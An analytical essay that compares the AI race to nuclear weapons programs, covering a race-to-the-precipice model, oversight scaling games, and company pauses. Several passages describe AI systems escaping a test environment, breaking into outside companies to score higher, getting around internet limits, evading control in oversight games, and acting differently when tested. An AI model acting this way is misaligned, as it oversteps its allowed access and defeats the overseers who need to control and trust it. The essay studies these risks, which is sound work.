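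*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces all 70 comments left by signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, because both could do great good and great harm. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but feared an arms race with China. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran its test anyway, and that countries racing to build AI might take similar risks.

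Others use the bomb to predict what governments will do. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares people who expect very powerful AI soon to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before officials took it seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord looks for practical lessons in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), treating the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", useful for spotting dangers but not as a map.

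### What the ignition story supports

Zhao's comment gets the history wrong. The physicists worried about nitrogen, not oxygen, and by July 1945 their calculations had convinced them that the test would not ignite the air. The Trinity test is therefore a poor example of leaders knowingly risking global catastrophe to beat a rival.

Ord's criticism is more accurate, because he objects to how the physicists checked their answer. He worries about the secrecy, and that wanting their own country to have the weapon could have biased them. As in his earlier work with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, he recommends having one team argue for the danger and another check the answer independently. He also doubts that a few scientists from one nation had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

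Ord again cites the Bravo test, whose designers assumed that only the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel would add to the explosion. The lithium-7 in the fuel contributed even more energy, and the yield was about three times the prediction. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was. His case for a better check is strong, but Bravo does not show that Trinity was a close call, because the Trinity bomb fell so far short of the energy needed for ignition that an error as large as Bravo's would not have mattered.

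Other events in the nuclear record better support Zhao's underlying fear. Mayak's leaders sent people to empty a reactor by hand because they would not wait three months, and managers at Windscale ignored a warning about flammable cartridges. Both groups accepted a known danger to workers and neighbors in order to meet a deadline, but no decision in these programs shows officials knowingly accepting a serious chance of human extinction for that reason.

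Ord also mentions the German program. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer. If the air had been easy to ignite, careful work at Los Alamos would not have protected anyone from a careless test in Germany.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

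A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, that costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

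s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

When two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 2 and have no information, the formula gives s = 1, so both are completely safe. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. Teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1 therefore choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.5, and the stronger team wins with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

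If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its lead is 0.5. If it stayed completely safe, the weaker team could cut precautions and overtake it. The stronger team therefore lowers its safety to 0.5. The weaker team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 50 percent.

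The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 percent | 23 percent |
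| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |

The race is safer when skill counts for more than cutting corners (a higher µ) and when there is less enmity between teams. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the figures in the first row become 60, 67 and 67 percent. Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But knowing rivals' capabilities too can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the last row.

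The wartime race with Germany doesn't fit well with the model's result that information raises the average risk. In 1942 Compton's guesses about the German program made him want to go faster, but Germany decided that year against a large effort to build a bomb. Accurate information would have reduced the pressure, because in the model a team that knows its lead is big enough can be completely safe and still win. With public information, e = 1 and µ = 2, the leader has a big enough lead a quarter of the time. Smaller leads are more common, which is why information raises the risk on average.

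The model also has one prize and a fixed set of competitors, but a team that loses its rival may find another. The Manhattan Project's leaders found new reasons to hurry once they had no German rival.

A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questions another of the model's assumptions, that precautions only slow a team down. The commenter suggests that AI developers may need some safety for their systems to work at all. Hanford's spare reactor tubes support this objection, although they protected production and not the people downwind. AI companies likewise have a commercial reason to make their products reliable for users, but less reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

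Safety can also fall behind without any competition. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models the growth of AI capability alongside the growth of oversight, the methods people use to monitor and control AI. In one example, developers shift research effort to oversight as AI improves. Capability research gets only 10 percent of the effort once AI is 100 times as capable as at the start, and only 1 percent at 10,000 times. This shift is just enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, but capability still grows exponentially. Oversight grows only roughly as the square root of capability, so a 10,000-fold gain in capability comes with about a hundredfold gain in oversight.

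That result depends on the assumption that oversight research gets harder quickly, which nobody has measured. Still, it suggests that ending the race would not be enough. Developers would also have to know how much their extra time and money improved safety.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes estimating the probability that superhuman AI escapes human control, which it calls the Compton constant. Co-author Max Tegmark, a physicist, told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025) that companies must calculate this probability before they build such a system, and that "we feel good about it" is not enough. He hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for international safety rules.

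The group tested nested oversight, in which people trust a weak AI to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. If any step fails, the whole chain fails. To estimate the odds of failure, the researchers had language models play four games in which one side tried to evade control and the other tried to stop it. In one game, a model hid a malicious function in a computer program and a second model inspected the code. In a different game, a model played an AI trying to escape from a company.

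Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent normally has about one chance in eleven of winning. The researchers estimated that if the first supervisor were rated 400 points below the strongest AI, nested oversight would succeed 9.4 percent of the time in the escape game, 10 percent in the code game and 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer. The figure for a debate game was 51.7 percent, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

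Tegmark estimated a 90 percent chance that highly advanced AI would threaten human existence, close to the failure rates in three of those games. The games are weak support for such a specific number. The researchers had told the models to deceive, and they acknowledge that playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. Real supervisors could also do things the games did not allow, such as switching the system off.

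Engels and colleagues add that the risk depends on how often people take it. If each occasion carries a probability p of permanently losing control, and occasions come at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one such occasion a month, a 10 percent risk each time gives a half-life of between six and seven months, and a risk of one in a thousand gives about 58 years. Measuring risk by half-life improves on the three-in-a-million threshold from Pearl Buck's article, which treated the risk as one people would take only once.

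The historical precedent is much weaker than the name suggests. Engels and colleagues give Compton's figure as three in a hundred thousand, and The Guardian gives one in three million, so the two newer versions differ by a factor of 90. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal but also write that the estimate led Compton to support the Trinity test. There is no good evidence that anyone calculated such a probability.

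Asking companies for a numerical risk estimate could still be worthwhile. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep the chance of serious core damage below one in 10,000 per year. A company claiming to meet such a standard would have to state its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. The danger is that officials would treat a rough guess as a measurement, particularly one produced by the company that wants to proceed.

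### Wartime language in Washington

Some American officials have used the Manhattan Project as a model for developing AI quickly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission calls for urgency and ambition comparable to the Manhattan Project's. The order is mainly about using AI to speed up scientific research, so its language is stronger evidence of a race than the program it launched.

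The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 is closer to the reasoning of the crash programs. It explicitly accepts that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar argument in Paris the previous year, saying that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The military strategy covers how the armed forces adopt AI, not how companies train it. But it tells commanders in advance to favor speed when a precaution would take time, and the managers who kept Mayak's reactor running in 1948 had much the same instruction.

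Policy has been mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Trump administration took on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry in April 2026. Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

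The United States therefore has some of the language of a crash program but not its structure. No single official directs the work, as Groves and Beria did, and no government has set a date by which superhuman AI must exist. Private investors supply most of the money, and they create their own pressure. Axios estimates that companies tied to AI make up about 40 percent of the stock market's value, so millions of people who own shares could lose money in a slowdown.

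### What the companies have done

Several people who work on AI describe effects of competition on safety that fit the nuclear record. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in a comment on the July statement that the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", although he did not think current development was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was keeping companies' work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks.

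These comments come from people who chose to sign a statement about slowing down, and none describes a specific case of a company skipping a precaution. The comments are still worth taking seriously because the signatories depend on these companies for their income and most used their own names.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models for serious risks, when they had previously had months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient. The shorter testing is a safety shortcut only if automated tests miss dangers that testers with more time would have found, and judging that requires access to both kinds of results.

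Anthropic's change of policy is clearer. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in the race model behaves almost the same way when capabilities are public, because its safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic has an honest argument that a pause by one careful company could leave AI development to careless ones. But Groves could have made the same argument until the spring of 1945, and he would have been wrong.

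OpenAI's behavior in the following months is the best evidence on the other side. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In *Path to Astra*, the company said it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run for longer. In September it paused training again after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

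A company in a fierce race can therefore stop, at least for weeks, and give up a release it expected to sell. That counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. Mayak's managers asked to stop their reactor for repairs in 1948, and their superiors refused.

The pauses are weaker evidence of lasting caution. OpenAI stopped only after its agents had caused harm or escaped their controls, and it decided for itself when to start again. A model held back from release also remains inside the company. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment that rules covering only public models could put the most advanced systems beyond independent scrutiny, so that society would "slow access without slowing the frontier". Britain dealt with a similar problem after Windscale by appointing inspectors who could refuse a license.

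### Agreements to slow down

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may lose its market, and a country may lose its lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to change those incentives, such as having competitors build trust, merge projects or agree to take fewer risks.

The wartime programs offer one example of successfully removing a race. Britain and the United States effectively merged their bomb projects. Ord thinks the Americans could hardly have finished the bomb during the war without British help. But the merger also sped up the project, and Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists Britain sent, gave the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

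The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviets in as partners before the end of the war to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord argues that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, also failed. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) concludes that such radical schemes can win broad support when people fear for their survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The endorsements of the July statement may deserve similar caution, since a company can support a future agreement without giving up anything now.

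Any agreement would also require each side to know what the other was doing. In the race model, such knowledge can make competitors take more risks, while secrecy makes it harder for them to trust one another. These findings are compatible if inspections come with enforceable limits. Knowing that a rival is close is dangerous when the only response is to go faster, but each side needs to know what its rival is doing to check that it has kept its promise.

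Some people doubt that a delay would change much. In *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He expects pauses in AI to have a similar effect. Barak, who works at OpenAI, later signed the July statement. This is consistent with his view because the statement asks only for the ability to slow down. His point about rivals catching up is a good one, because in the race model close competitors take the most risks. But a delay can be useful even if the technology arrives anyway. At Mayak, waiting three more months would have left the reactor fuel far less radioactive. A pause in AI has no such automatic benefit, so its value would depend on the safety work done during it.

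### Where the comparison fails

Companies in the AI race sell products and publish many of their results, so they are less likely than the wartime and Cold War programs to misjudge a rival's progress. Compton had to guess at the state of the German program, and Americans in the late 1950s built missiles to close a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. An AI company can test a rival's model on the day of its release, and Axios reports that freely available Chinese models are catching up with American ones. Outsiders still cannot easily see unreleased models or know whether the Chinese government intends to race for superhuman AI.

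Employees of AI companies are also freer than the people at Los Alamos or Mayak were. They can resign, talk to reporters and organize a public statement, so a warning is more likely to reach the public. Ord gave two further differences in 2022: the world was not on the brink of total war, and AI was not a weapon. The second has become less reassuring as governments adopt AI for military use and AI agents break into computer systems.

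The timing of the danger is different too. Trinity was a single event on a known date, so the physicists could concentrate their checks on one bomb. Companies release AI systems every few months and use them internally before that. They can learn from small failures, as OpenAI did in July, whereas the physicists could not have learned from igniting the atmosphere. But repeated success is reassuring only if the next system resembles the last. Louis Slotin's experience with one core misled him about a method that had been dangerous all along, and AI systems also become more capable each time.

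The most important difference is in the science. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could put an upper limit on the fusion rate by assuming that every collision caused fusion. AI researchers have no agreed quantity that they could deliberately overestimate in this way. Ord points out that even the word "conservative" causes confusion, because AI developers use it to mean assuming that progress will be no faster than expected, while safety specialists use it to mean assuming that progress will be faster.

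Expert estimates reflect this lack of theory. Engels and colleagues contrast two pioneers of modern AI: Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the likely outcome, and Yann LeCun, who considers the risk negligible. They put the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 20 percent. Bethe and Teller also disagreed in 1942, but they accepted the same physics and could settle the matter by calculating. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system may also act differently when it can tell that it is being tested, so even a long series of good results might not settle what it will do in use.
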